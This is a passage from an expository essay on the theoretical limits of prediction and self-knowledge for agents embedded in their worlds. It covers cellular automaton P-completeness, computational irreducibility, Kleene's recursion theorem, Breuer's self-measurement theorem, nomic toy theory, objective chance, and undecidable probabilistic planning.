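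Moore and Nordahl proved that predicting certain model gases is P-complete. In the simplest of these gases, particles move along the lines of a square grid, and two that collide head-on turn 90 degrees. A particle stands for 1 and a missing particle for 0, and carefully placed collisions act as AND and NOT gates. The gas can therefore encode any logic circuit, with the output given by the state of one site at a set time, and nobody knows how to evaluate an arbitrary circuit much faster than level by level. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete.

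Unlike the diagonal argument, these results limit prediction only if NC and P are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Even then, they do not rule out every shortcut. Moore and Nordahl show, under a related unproved assumption, that predicting t ticks of their gases takes at least about √t parallel rounds. This leaves open a method that predicts a million ticks in about a thousand rounds. They conjecture that no method does better than explicit simulation.

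Theyssier (2021) explains in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* that the difficulty of predicting an automaton at a given tick does not determine the difficulty of predicting whether a state will ever appear. In a "freezing" automaton, a cell can only move down a fixed scale of states, for example from 2 to 1 to 0. For freezing automata on a single row, a parallel computer can predict any given tick quickly, yet for some of them it is undecidable whether a given state will ever appear. Theyssier also constructs an automaton with the reverse property, in which a marker sweeps back and forth across a closed zone and performs one step of a computation on each rightward pass. The zone loses a cell whenever the marker bounces off an edge. Predicting a given tick can be P-complete, but it is easy to determine whether a given state will ever appear because every finite zone soon shrinks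 away.

The number of dimensions also affects how hard prediction is. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) describes a freezing majority rule that is easy to predict on a single row, but predicting a two-dimensional automaton built from it is P-complete.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a broader claim in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it step by step. Wolfram points out that a predictor is itself a physical system, so it is presumably no more powerful than a universal computer. If the system being predicted is also a universal computer, the predictor can't be expected to do better in general than simulating it step by step. He proposes that irreducibility is common in nature, even among systems that are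 not universal.

The diagonal argument supports the first part of this, with the qualifications about speed. If a simple automaton needs t² ticks to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the argument only rules out predicting T of its ticks in much less than √T steps. The second part is a conjecture, and a complicated-looking pattern is weak evidence for it. Running the automaton Rule 158 for n steps from one black cell takes about n² updates, yet Zwirn and Delahaye can write down the nth row directly, because every even-numbered row repeats 1110 and ends in 1. They see no such formula for Rule 30, whose pattern is much more irregular, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

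Neither P-completeness nor the time hierarchy theorem would settle Wolfram's question for Rule 30 started from one black cell, because those results are about families of inputs. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that the question also applies to a single fixed start.

A definition of irreducibility that requires every predictor to pass through exactly the same states as the system is too strict, because a program could follow slightly altered states and correct the last one. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore call a process irreducible if any program that computes step n, for every n, must produce data along the way from which each earlier step can be quickly recovered. They prove that no program can then compute step n faster than an efficient simulation. Israeli and Goldenfeld, for lack of a better definition, treat "irreducible" and "undecidable"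 as interchangeable. Theyssier's freezing automata give a reason to distinguish the two, since some of them are undecidable in the long run but still allow large shortcuts in predicting their state at any given time step.

### If the world is finite

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the limits found in physical systems are "inviolable". But the proofs assume a system with unlimited room. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, such as the twelve-hour clock, a simulation can determine whether any given event will ever happen.

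Moore's particle is vulnerable to this objection because its position has to encode the whole tape. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) estimates that a tape of n cells requires a precision of about 2⁻ⁿ. If differences in position mattered down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, each coordinate of a particle in a box one metre wide could store only about 116 binary digits.

I think the objection is correct, but it doesn't help a predictor inside the world very much. A Game of Life on a bounded grid of 20 by 20 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹²⁰. A computer outside the grid can settle any question about whether something will ever happen in it by storing the current state in 400 bits and counting ticks in another 400, until the count reaches 2⁴⁰⁰. At 10¹⁸ ticks a second, this could take about 10¹⁰² seconds. A predictor made of those 400 cells doesn't have room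 for the 800 bits this method needs.

Faster methods may exist for particular patterns. But Wolfram notes that finding the fate of a pattern in a universal automaton on a finite grid is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve in any amount of time. Computer scientists suspect that no fast general method exists for such problems, though this too is unproved. These results are about grids of every size, and for any one grid a finite table could list all the answers. An embedded predictor would not have enough memory to store that table. So in a finite world the predictor is limited by time and memory, and a large enough computer outside that world would not have this problem.

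### Irreducible details and easy averages

An agent rarely needs to know the state of every cell. Moore and Nordahl mention an automaton of colliding billiard balls that can carry out any computation, but its average behaviour on a large scale follows the heat equation, which is easy to solve. An agent in such a world could predict how a warm region will cool without knowing where any one ball will end up.

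Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simplifications of this kind in the 256 simplest one-row automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single label, and checked whether the current labels alone determined the next ones. Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns, but if we label a block of three cells black only when all three are black, the labels follow a simple rule under which solid black regions shrink at a steady rate.

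They found such a grouping for 240 of the 256 rules, but an agent could predict less than this number suggests. One grouping for Rule 110 merges only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks, which leaves the behaviour about as complicated as before. Another tracks a five-cell pattern that the rule can never produce, so an agent could use it to predict only that the pattern won't appear after the start.

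Averages over unlimited time can be as hard as the details. Suppose a lamp stays off until a certain program halts and then stays on forever. In the long run, the fraction of time it is on is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't, so no program can compute this fraction for every such lamp. Moore makes the same point about his particle. Its average behaviour over any finite period is computable, but its long-term average is not. (Chances raise a similar problem in worlds that are not deterministic.)

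### Do agents and subsystems inherit the limit?

Two papers from 2025 try to extend these limits. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, considers an agent that predicts a chaotic world from imprecise measurements. If the first error is ε, and errors grow at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), then the prediction exceeds a tolerated error δ no later than

$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

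Ganguly's main proposition is that the agent can't compute how long its own predictions will stay accurate, for arbitrary deterministic worlds with positive λ. The paper's proof sketch draws on the halting problem, Gödel's second theorem and the behaviour of chaotic simulations, but it doesn't construct a family of chaotic worlds in which finding this horizon would solve the halting problem.

The assumption of chaos makes the proposition harder to prove. An agent that knows λ and C can use the formula to find a time by which its predictions must have failed. For an error of one part in a million that doubles daily, that time is twenty days. The agent then has a limited period to check, whereas the halting problem is hard because there is no such limit.

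A version without chaos is easy to prove using the lamp. Suppose the agent always predicts that the lamp will be off. Its predictions stay accurate until the program halts, or forever if it never does. No method can compute the agent's horizon for every such lamp, because that method would solve the halting problem. In a particular world, the horizon may still be long, and the agent may still be able to know it. Ganguly also suggests that finite horizons may help explain why language models drift over long chains of reasoning, but calls this illustrative rather than empirical.

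Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, claims that the parts of an undecidable system inherit its undecidability. Write f_A for the behaviour of the whole system and f_B for that of a part, and suppose that

$$f_A(x) = z(f_B(x), \psi(x))$$

where z and ψ are computable functions that always give an answer. If no program computes f_A, Bulin proves, then no program computes f_B. The proof is short and correct: if f_B were computable, we could combine it with ψ and z and compute f_A. Bulin denies that this is just the familiar fact that combining computable functions gives another computable function, but it is that fact read backwards.

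The equation assumes that everything except B is computable, so B must be the source of the difficulty. If B is a device that reports whether programs halt, and A reverses its reports, then B is not computable. Bulin's appendix also requires B to be necessary, meaning that no computable function could get f_A from ψ alone. This requirement adds nothing, because such a function would make f_A computable.

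In the Game of Life, each cell follows a rule that anyone can apply by counting neighbours. A single update of one cell is easy to compute, and so is the state of any finite region at a given tick. Undecidability arises because the rule is applied to an unlimited number of cells for an unlimited time. The Game of Life therefore doesn't fit Bulin's conclusion that models of subsystems can't in general capture an undecidable system.

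## Can an agent hold a complete description of itself?

An agent that predicts its world by simulating it has to include itself in the simulation, so it needs a description of itself. This could describe its program, its complete present state or its future output. The program is a fixed text. The state also includes the contents of the agent's memory and sensors, which change as the program runs. An agent can know its program without knowing its state, and even if it knows both, it may not be able to predict what it will do.

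### A program that prints itself

At first sight, a machine can't contain its own program. Finlayson, in *Recursion Theorem*, gives the intuition: a machine that builds another machine seems to have to be more complicated than the one it builds, and nothing is more complicated than itself. Yet this line in the programming language Python prints exactly its own text:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
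```

The text between the quotation marks, which the program stores under the name s, is a template with a gap marked %r. The last instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. (The double %% prints as a single %.) The template doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because the program uses it twice, as the text to print and as the filling for the gap.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do much more with their own text than print it. Write φₙ for the function that program n computes. Take any computable rule f that uses a program's text x and an input y. Then there is a program n such that, for every y,

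$$\varphi_n(y) = f(n, y)$$

(If one side runs forever, so does the other.) Program n applies the rule to its own text without being given that text. For example, if f multiplies the length of a text by y, then n multiplies the length of its own text by y.

The proof also uses one text twice. Let s(x) be the text of a program that takes an input y and runs program x on the pair (x, y). Let e be a program that takes a pair (x, y) and computes f(s(x), y). Now choose n = s(e). On input y, program n runs e on the pair (e, y), and the result is f(s(e), y), which is f(n, y).

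The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives another form of this recursion theorem. For every computable way of rewriting programs, some program computes the same function after the rewriting as before. The entry cites the logician Robert Soare, who thinks the proof is "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails". The reversed diagonal in the halting proof can't match any row of the table, but the rewritten diagonal in Kleene's proof is itself a row. That row must cross the diagonal, and at the crossing the rewriting doesn't change the function computed.

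### From the program to its output

An agent that has its own program may still be unable to tell what the program will do. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide for every program, from its text, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the functions of all programs have that property or none do. Always returning an answer is one property that no program can decide in this way.

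The recursion theorem also makes the halting proof more direct, because the program that contradicts the halting tester can obtain its own code instead of receiving it as input. So an agent with access to its own program can falsify a general predictor by running the predictor on that program and then doing the opposite of what it predicts.

Some programs can still predict themselves. One can obtain its own text and print the sentence "The program with this text prints one sentence and stops", which is true. (An agent that is still deciding what to do has a harder problem, because its forecast may affect its decision.)

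### Describing the describing

Popper also argued that a machine's description of itself can never be complete, because it would have to include the process of making the description. If a machine records its entire state at noon, making the record changes its memory, so the finished record no longer matches its current state. The machine can add a note about having made the record, but the note changes its memory again. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* similarly falls further behind as he writes, because he takes a year to write about the first day of his life.

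The argument works against a machine that lists its memory cell by cell, because a memory of a thousand cells can't hold a separate list of what is in all thousand. But a description can be much shorter than such a list. Suppose a deterministic machine starts with its program, n, and an otherwise blank memory, and receives no input. It writes "the state of program n one million steps after the start", with the text of n spelled out, and then waits. At the millionth step, this phrase specifies the machine's complete current state, including the cells that contain the phrase. The machine doesn't need to add that it wrote the phrase, because the writing was part of the first million steps.

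This description is complete but hard to use. To find out what a particular cell contains, the machine may have to rerun its program for a million steps, and by then its state will have changed. The description is also complete only if the machine has received no outside input. A machine with sensors would have to include every signal it had received, and might not have enough memory to store them.

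### Four records for eight worlds

An agent can sometimes hold a complete description of its own state. Holding one in every possible state is much harder, especially if the description must also cover the rest of the world.

Suppose a world consists of three bits, two of which make up the agent. Any record the agent has must be one of its own four states (00, 01, 10 or 11), but the world has eight. If the agent is in state 01, for example, the third bit could be 0 or 1. The agent does better if some of the eight states can't occur. If the third bit always equals the agent's first bit, only four world states are possible, and an agent that knows this rule knows the state of the whole world.

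We can't tell by counting whether an infinite system can hold a complete description of itself, because one real number can encode two others. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, and the same method works for numbers with endless digits. An agent whose state is a single real number therefore seems to have room for a description of itself and of something else.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that an observer still can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) restates the condition behind this result in terms of restrictions. Write R(w) for the state the observer is in when the whole system is in state w. Suppose there are two states of the whole system such that

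$$w \neq w' \quad\text{and}\quad R(w) = R(w')$$

The observer's record is part of the observer's state, so it is the same in w and w′, and the observer can't tell them apart. In a classical world, such a pair exists whenever something outside the observer can vary while the observer's state stays the same.

Alternating digits doesn't avoid this. Suppose the agent's number is 0.1324. If the number outside it could be either 0.34 or 0.35, the same agent could exist in two possible worlds, and 0.1324 can be an accurate record of at most one of them.

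Breuer's result holds whether the laws are deterministic or stochastic, because the argument compares two states at a single moment. The laws affect how the world reaches those states, but they can't make the observer's record differ when the observer's whole state is the same. Even if the observer reads its record by a random internal process, each possible reading has the same probability in w and w′.

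The laws do matter for knowledge of the past. In a deterministic world, if w and w′ can both occur today, they come from different states yesterday. An observer that can't tell w from w′ today also can't tell which of the two earlier states the world was in. But if the laws involve chance, one state yesterday could lead to either w or w′, so the observer might know yesterday's world exactly without knowing today's.

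In quantum mechanics, two joint states of an observer and an object can be identical except for the correlations between the observer and the object. Breuer infers that an observer can't measure all of its correlations with something outside it. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, adds that a measuring device can't determine whether the joint state contains interference terms, which distinguish a quantum superposition from an ordinary mixture of alternatives. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) objects that Breuer assumed, without deriving it, that a standard averaging procedure gives the observer's state in each individual measurement. It calculates that state another way and reaches a different conclusion. The dispute is about what R should be in quantum mechanics, so it doesn't affect the classical argument.

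### Agents in a deterministic toy physics

Breuer's theorem says that the observer must miss something, but not what. Fankhauser and colleagues worked this out for a simplified physics that they call nomic toy theory. Every system in it has some number of positions, q₁ to qₙ, and the same number of momenta, p₁ to pₙ. The laws are deterministic and reversible, and they resemble those of classical mechanics. In particular, they preserve the Poisson bracket, a number that we can calculate for any two linear quantities. For X = aq + bp and Y = cq + dp, where q and p belong to one particle,

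$$\{X, Y\} = ad - bc$$

For several particles, we add up the results for each one. The position and momentum of one particle have bracket 1. The positions of two different particles have bracket 0. The particles' relative position, q₁ − q₂, and total momentum, p₁ + p₂, also have bracket 0, because the first particle contributes 1 and the second contributes −1.

An agent, or "toy subject", is a system like any other, except that it has direct access to half of its coordinates, which are called "manifest". The manifest coordinates must all have bracket 0 with one another. The standard example is a measuring device that has direct access to the position of its pointer but not to the pointer's momentum. To measure an object, the agent starts with its pointer at a known position and interacts with the object. It learns a property of the object if the pointer's final position determines what that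 property was before the interaction, whatever the pointer's initial momentum.

Write S for the object and A for the agent. This interaction measures the object's position:

$$q_S \to q_S, \quad p_S \to p_S - p_A, \quad q_A \to q_A + q_S, \quad p_A \to p_A$$

Suppose the object has position 3 and momentum 5, and the pointer has position 0 and momentum 2. After the interaction, the pointer is correctly at 3, but the object's momentum has dropped to 3. If the pointer's momentum had been 7, the pointer would still have ended at 3, but the object's momentum would have dropped to −2. The agent can't correct for this disturbance because it can't tell the two cases apart.

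The main theorem is that an agent can learn several quantities together if and only if every pair of them has Poisson bracket 0. So it can learn the relative position and total momentum of two particles, but no interaction lets it learn both the position and the momentum of a single particle.

This follows from the brackets between pointer positions. After the interaction, the positions of any two pointers have bracket 0 with each other, and because the laws preserve brackets, this is still true when the final positions are written in terms of the initial coordinates. Each final position is the sum of a part from the object and a part from the agent. If the agent's part contained an unknown initial momentum, the reading wouldn't reveal the object's property, so it can contain only initial pointer positions, which contribute nothing to the bracket. The two quantities from the object must therefore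 have bracket 0 with each other. Conversely, Fankhauser and colleagues construct an interaction that copies any set of quantities with zero brackets into an agent's pointers.

An agent could try measuring twice. Recording the object's momentum in a first pointer shifts the object's position by that pointer's unknown momentum. A second pointer then records the shifted position. The agent now knows the exact position and momentum the object had between the measurements. But it doesn't know the original position, and the second measurement has disturbed the momentum, so it doesn't know the object's present state either.

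If the agent knew the first pointer's momentum, it could subtract the shift and recover the original position. It could measure this momentum in advance with a third pointer. But that would move the first pointer by the third one's unknown momentum, making the reading of the object's momentum wrong by the same amount. To record where the first pointer now stands, the agent would need a fourth pointer, which would disturb the first one's momentum again. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that adding more pointers leads to an infinite regress. Their theorem covers all these attempts, because the pointers together still make up one agent.

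### What counts as knowing

Fankhauser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with direct access to its own complete state could learn everything about an object. Their definition excludes such agents because it requires an agent's manifest coordinates to have bracket 0. The theorem shows that, for an agent restricted in this way, the laws impose the same restriction on what it can learn about anything it measures, but it doesn't show that every possible agent in a classical world must be restricted. They also assume that the agent starts with no knowledge of the object, reasoning that it could only have gained such knowledge through an earlier interaction.

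Breuer's theorem rests on a weaker assumption, that an observer's record is part of its own state. This makes it less clear what the theorem implies about an agent's knowledge of itself alone. If an agent's complete state counts as its record of that state, every system, including a stone, trivially knows itself. If only part of the state counts, such as the part the agent can report or use in its calculations, Breuer's argument applies with the agent as the whole system and that part as the observer. The agent then can't distinguish all its own states if the rest of it can vary while that part stays the same.

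*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument. An observer perfectly observes a definite yes-or-no property if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. To observe itself perfectly, it must therefore be right in all of its own states. Aerts also requires that for every state in which the observer answers a question, there is another in which it gives the opposite answer. An observer that asks itself in this opposite-answer state whether it observes perfectly runs into a contradiction like the liar paradox. Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

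The requirement of a reversed state seems too strong. Aerts defends it by saying that we haven't observed a property if we would have got the same answer without it. But this only requires the answer to depend on the property. A light that glows exactly when a device's battery is charged meets this condition, even if the device has no state in which the light means the opposite. Aerts accepts that real observers can observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success, and says only that they can't observe whether they have done so. A second observer could check, but would face the same problem with its own observation.

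Knowing a value is also different from being able to predict or measure it. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that an automaton that measures itself can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities, but can't know both values at the same time. If a correct prediction counts as knowledge, the same automaton would know both.

### Short and approximate self-models

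A self-model can be short and still exact, as the description of the machine at its millionth step was. But compression doesn't increase the number of different records an agent can have. An agent with k bits has 2ᵏ states under any code, so it can have separate records for at most 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ states of an n-bit system. If the agent has ten fewer bits than the system, that is at most one state in 1,024. A good code uses those records for the states that are most likely to occur.

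An approximate self-model uses the same record for many different states. A computer with billions of bits of memory can store its temperature, its battery level and the amount of free memory in a few dozen bits. Breuer's theorem allows this because it only rules out distinguishing *all* the states.

Approximation also weakens the limit in the toy theory. Suppose the agent knows that each pointer's momentum is between −0.001 and 0.001. It can then measure an object's momentum exactly and its position to within 0.001, since the first measurement shifts the position by no more than that. This fits the usual view of classical physics that measurement has, at least in principle, a negligible effect on the observed system (Fiorentino and Weigert 2026). Svozil (2016) likewise notes that one could argue that the disturbance can be made as small as we like, which would remove the limits on self-observation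 for all practical purposes. He models this with two coupled oscillators, where the observed one has a very large mass.

An agent still has to find out that its pointer's momentum is small, and in the toy theory an agent that starts out knowing nothing can't learn this by measurement. Friction might bring the pointer to rest, but only by passing its motion to surroundings that were already fairly still, and the agent would have to know that they were. Real agents usually begin with some information of this kind, for instance because a manufacturer has tested their instruments.

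How well an approximate self-model predicts depends on which details it leaves out. A computer can usually forecast when its battery will run out without knowing the contents of its memory. But if its program shuts down when a certain memory bit is 1, and the self-model leaves out that bit, the forecast could be wrong by hours.

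## What can be known in a world with real chance?

If an agent's battery forecast is wrong because its self-model leaves out a memory bit, adding the bit can correct the forecast. But in an indeterministic world, an agent with a complete model may still not know what will happen. Suppose the laws give every toss of a certain coin a 0.7 chance of landing heads, whatever else is true of the world beforehand. Even the best possible predictor can know nothing more about the next toss than that chance.

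### The floor of 0.881 bits

If the predictor has to name a side, it should name heads every time, and it will be right on about 70 percent of tosses. If it instead named heads at random 70 percent of the time, it would be right on about 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

A predictor that states probabilities needs a different score. A common one is surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever happened. A forecast of one half costs one bit either way. Certainty costs nothing if it is right and infinitely much if it is wrong. A predictor that gives heads the probability q has an expected surprise of

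$$S(q) = -0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.881 bits. It is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and about 1.10 bits at q = 0.9, so a predictor that overconfident does worse than one that has no information about the coin and always assigns a probability of one half.

The predictor cannot lower the floor by using past outcomes. Whatever it computes from them, it assigns heads some probability q before the toss, and the chance of heads is still 0.7. Its expected surprise is therefore at least 0.881 bits on each toss, and the same bound holds for its expected average over any number of tosses.

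A predictor can still be lucky when it forecasts the true chance. If a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads lands heads ten times in a row, a predictor that always says 0.7 loses only about 0.515 bits per toss. But a rival is unlikely to get far ahead of that predictor by luck. We can compare the two by dividing the probability that the rival gave to the whole sequence of outcomes by the probability that the 0.7 forecasts gave it. The expected value of this ratio is 1, so the chance that it reaches 2ᵏ, which would put the rival k bits ahead, is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Even after a million tosses, the rival has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being ten bits ahead.

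A predictor that doesn't know a coin's chance of heads at the start can still do almost as well as one that does. After h heads in n tosses, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Over a thousand tosses, a predictor using this rule has an expected total surprise only about four bits higher than if it had known the chance all along.

Compare the coin with a deterministic device that shows heads when the next decimal digit of π is between 0 and 6, and tails otherwise. About 70 percent of the digits that people have computed are in this range, so an agent that knows only this frequency will also average about 0.881 bits. But an agent that calculates the digits in time can bring its surprise down to zero. Landsman (2019), in *Randomness?*, points out that the opposite of randomness in Laplace's sense is full knowledge and computing power, and not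 determinism. He quotes John Arbuthnot, who wrote in 1692 that a die must fall as its force and direction determine, and that chance is "nothing but the want of Art". More art, meaning skill, would help with the digits of π but not with the coin. (An agent that sees only the outcomes may not be able to tell which of the two it is watching.)

### From chance to credence

This calculation doesn't explain why an agent should trust the chance, because it used the chance to work out the expected surprise. Someone whose credence in heads was 0.4 would expect a forecast of 0.4 to do best. Lewis's Principal Principle supplies the missing link. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) gives a formal version:

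$$P_0(A \mid C^A_x E) = x$$

Here P₀ is the agent's credence before it has any evidence, A is an outcome such as heads, and C with its two indices is the proposition that the current chance of A is x. E is any further evidence, provided that it is "admissible" and that the agent's initial credence in C and E together is above zero.

Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only through the outcome's chance. The philosopher Vranas counts information about the past and about other chances as admissible. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of an inadmissible prediction from a reliable crystal ball, which shows the coin landing heads. An agent that sees this should be almost certain of heads, even if it knows that the chance is one half. Similarly, the floor of 0.881 bits doesn't apply to a predictor with information from the future.

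Lewis asks us to imagine a coin with an off-centre weight that has landed heads on 86 of 100 tosses. Duplicates of it land heads about 90 percent of the time, yet you remain certain that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Lewis says your credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50 percent, because the record is relevant only as evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of the chance.

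The record would matter a great deal to an agent that was unsure of the chance of heads. Suppose it starts with equal credence in a chance of 0.5 and a chance of 0.7, so its credence in heads is 0.6. After 86 heads in 100 tosses, it should favour 0.7 by about three billion to one, and its credence in heads on the next toss should be almost exactly 0.7.

The Principal Principle faces a problem on the Humean view of laws, on which the chances, like the laws, summarise everything that ever happens. In a crude version of this view, a coin is tossed ten times in the whole history of the world, and the chance of heads is the proportion of heads. If seven tosses land heads, the chance is 0.7, and ten heads in a row have a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. But if all ten had landed heads, the chance would have been 1. An agent that knows the chance is 0.7 can therefore rule out ten heads, yet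 the principle requires it to give ten heads a credence of about 3 percent.

According to *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, Lewis at first despaired of solving this problem, but by 1994 the work of Michael Thau and Ned Hall had persuaded him that a small adjustment to the meaning of "chance" would make it harmless. One repair sets the credence in an outcome equal to its chance *given* that the theory of chance is true. This correctly gives ten heads a credence of zero in the example. It also leaves the credence in heads on the first toss at 0.7, because seven of the ten tosses land heads and the first is as likely as any other to be one of them. Philosophers haven't agreed on the right repair, but the choice makes little difference to ordinary forecasts of one toss.

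### What a coin adds to a computer

An agent that tosses a fair coin forever and writes down the results will, with probability 1, produce a sequence that no program can print. This is because the programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the coin has zero chance of matching the output of any one of them. But the agent can't control which uncomputable sequence it gets, so the coin doesn't give it a way around the halting theorem.

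In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* that this lack of control is decisive. (This is Edward Moore, not the Moore of the mirrors.) Enumerating a set means listing its members, in any order, without leaving any out. An ordinary machine can enumerate the programs that halt by running all of them a few steps at a time. It can't enumerate the programs that never halt, because we could then decide whether any program halts by waiting to see which list it appears on. The theorem is that if a machine with a coin of computable bias has any positive chance of enumerating exactly a given set, then some ordinary machine can enumerate that set too.

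Suppose the coin machine has a one-in-a-million chance of listing exactly the set S. Some finite run of opening tosses must raise this chance above one half. We can write those tosses into an ordinary machine and have it simulate every possible continuation in parallel. For each number, the machine adds up the chances of the continuations that have listed it so far, and prints the number once the total passes one half. It eventually prints every member of S. It never prints any other number, because only continuations that fail to list exactly S can contain one, and their total chance is below one half. We may not know which opening tosses to write in, but the theorem only requires that a suitable machine exists.

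The proof needs a computable bias so that the ordinary machine can add up the chances. Ord and Kieu (2004), in *Using Biased Coins as Oracles*, show what can happen without one. Imagine a coin whose chance of heads is a number between 0 and 1 that encodes the halting problem: its nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A machine can estimate this chance by tossing the coin and counting heads. To get within 1/2ᵏ of it, with a probability of error of at most 1/2ʲ, it is enough to make

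$$2^{\,j+2k-2}$$

tosses. For k = j = 10, that is about 268 million.

An estimate can be very close and still give the wrong digits, just as 0.4999 and 0.5001 are close but differ in every decimal place. The machine keeps improving its estimate until both a 0 and a 1 appear after the binary digit it needs, and the remaining error is too small to change that digit. It can then decide whether any given program halts, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Each further binary digit of accuracy takes four times as many tosses.

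Nobody could deliberately make this coin, because a program that calculated the required bias would already solve the halting problem. One might still occur naturally. Ord and Kieu show that an infinitely precise bias isn't necessary, since a series of coins with ordinary fractions as biases would also work if those fractions approached the right uncomputable number quickly enough. But an agent that found such a coin would have trouble recognising it, because any finite number of tosses leaves a range of plausible biases that includes computable ones.

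### A finite world with an undecidable question

Chance can also make a decidable question undecidable. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, a simulation can settle whether an event ever happens. In other worlds with finitely many states, an agent chooses among finitely many actions, each of which moves the world from one state to another with probabilities the agent knows, but the agent can observe the current state only partly or not at all. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such world, whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold.

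The result already holds when the agent observes nothing, so that a plan is just a list of actions. Write π for the agent's starting probabilities for the states, M₁ to Mₘ for the tables of transition probabilities of the actions it takes, and f for a column with a 1 for each goal state and a 0 for every other state. The question is whether any list of actions satisfies

$$\pi^T M_1 M_2 \cdots M_m f > \lambda$$

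where λ is the threshold. If every action had a definite result, a plan would only decide where each of the n starting states ended up. There are nⁿ ways to do this, so an algorithm could check them all. When actions have chancy results, longer plans can keep producing new probabilities forever, and this check is no longer available.

Madani and colleagues adapted an earlier theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are the same thing as unobserved worlds of this kind. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) explains a proof of that theorem that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989. The proof begins with a two-counter machine, which has a finite program and two counters that can each hold any whole number. At each step, the machine checks whether either counter is at zero, then raises each counter by one, lowers it by one, or leaves it unchanged.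 These machines can carry out any computation, so whether they halt is undecidable.

For each two-counter machine, we design a world in which every action writes one symbol, and the agent's plan is supposed to be a transcript of the machine running until it halts. Each entry in the transcript shows the value of one counter as a row of 0s and the value of the other as a row of 1s. The world has a fixed number of states, which is enough to check that the transcript starts and ends properly and applies the right instruction at each step. But it can't check directly that the counters change correctly from one entry to the next, because their values may be too large for it to store.

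It compares them by tossing coins. Suppose it must decide whether two rows, of i and j symbols, have the same length. It tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in the first row, an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in both rows. A coin is "lucky" if all its tosses land heads. If red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is, it answers "different". If blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is, it answers "same". Otherwise it gives no answer, which is nearly always the outcome.

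When the rows are equally long, all four coins get the same number of tosses, so the two verdicts are equally likely. But for rows of 10 and 22 symbols, red gets only 20 tosses, while blue and green get 32 each. The chance that red is lucky is 1 in 2²⁰, and the chance that blue or green is lucky is at most 1 in 2³¹, so "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "same". Rows closer in length would give a weaker signal, so the world also records the difference in length modulo 12, which reveals any difference that isn't a multiple of 12.

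A transcript's result is "correct" if every comparison in it comes out "same" and "incorrect" if every comparison comes out "different". The two results are equally likely for a true transcript, but for a false one "incorrect" is more than 2,048 times as likely as "correct". Both are extremely rare, so the plan has to repeat the transcript many times. The world moves to the goal at the first "correct" result, unless ten "incorrect" results come first.

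If the two-counter machine halts, a true transcript exists, and the chance that ten "incorrect" results come before the first "correct" is 1 in 1,024. With enough repetitions, the plan reaches the goal with a probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every transcript is false, and no plan reaches the goal with a probability above 0.01. The gap is so wide that even a rough estimate of the best achievable probability would distinguish the two cases and so solve the halting problem. Therefore, no algorithm can produce such an estimate in general.

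The plans in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of its transcript, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ copies for ten steps. The world can be small, though. In a different proof, Rote constructs a single world with 11 states and 53 actions, where all the transition probabilities are fixed and known. The question is undecidable in this world when only the agent's starting probabilities vary.

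*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* extends the result to a broad class of problems in which the agent has no fixed deadline and only probabilistic information about the state. Both conditions matter. With k actions and a deadline of T steps, an agent that observes nothing has only kᵀ full-length plans to check. If the agent can always see the state, it needs to choose only one action for each state, and it can calculate the chances for each such policy with equations like those for the random walk.

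The undecidability also depends on asking *how* likely success is. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) reports that, in the ordinary, non-quantum case, it is decidable whether a policy can reach a goal state. For example, an algorithm can find out whether a plan has any chance of success by tracking only which states are possible, and n states form only 2ⁿ sets.

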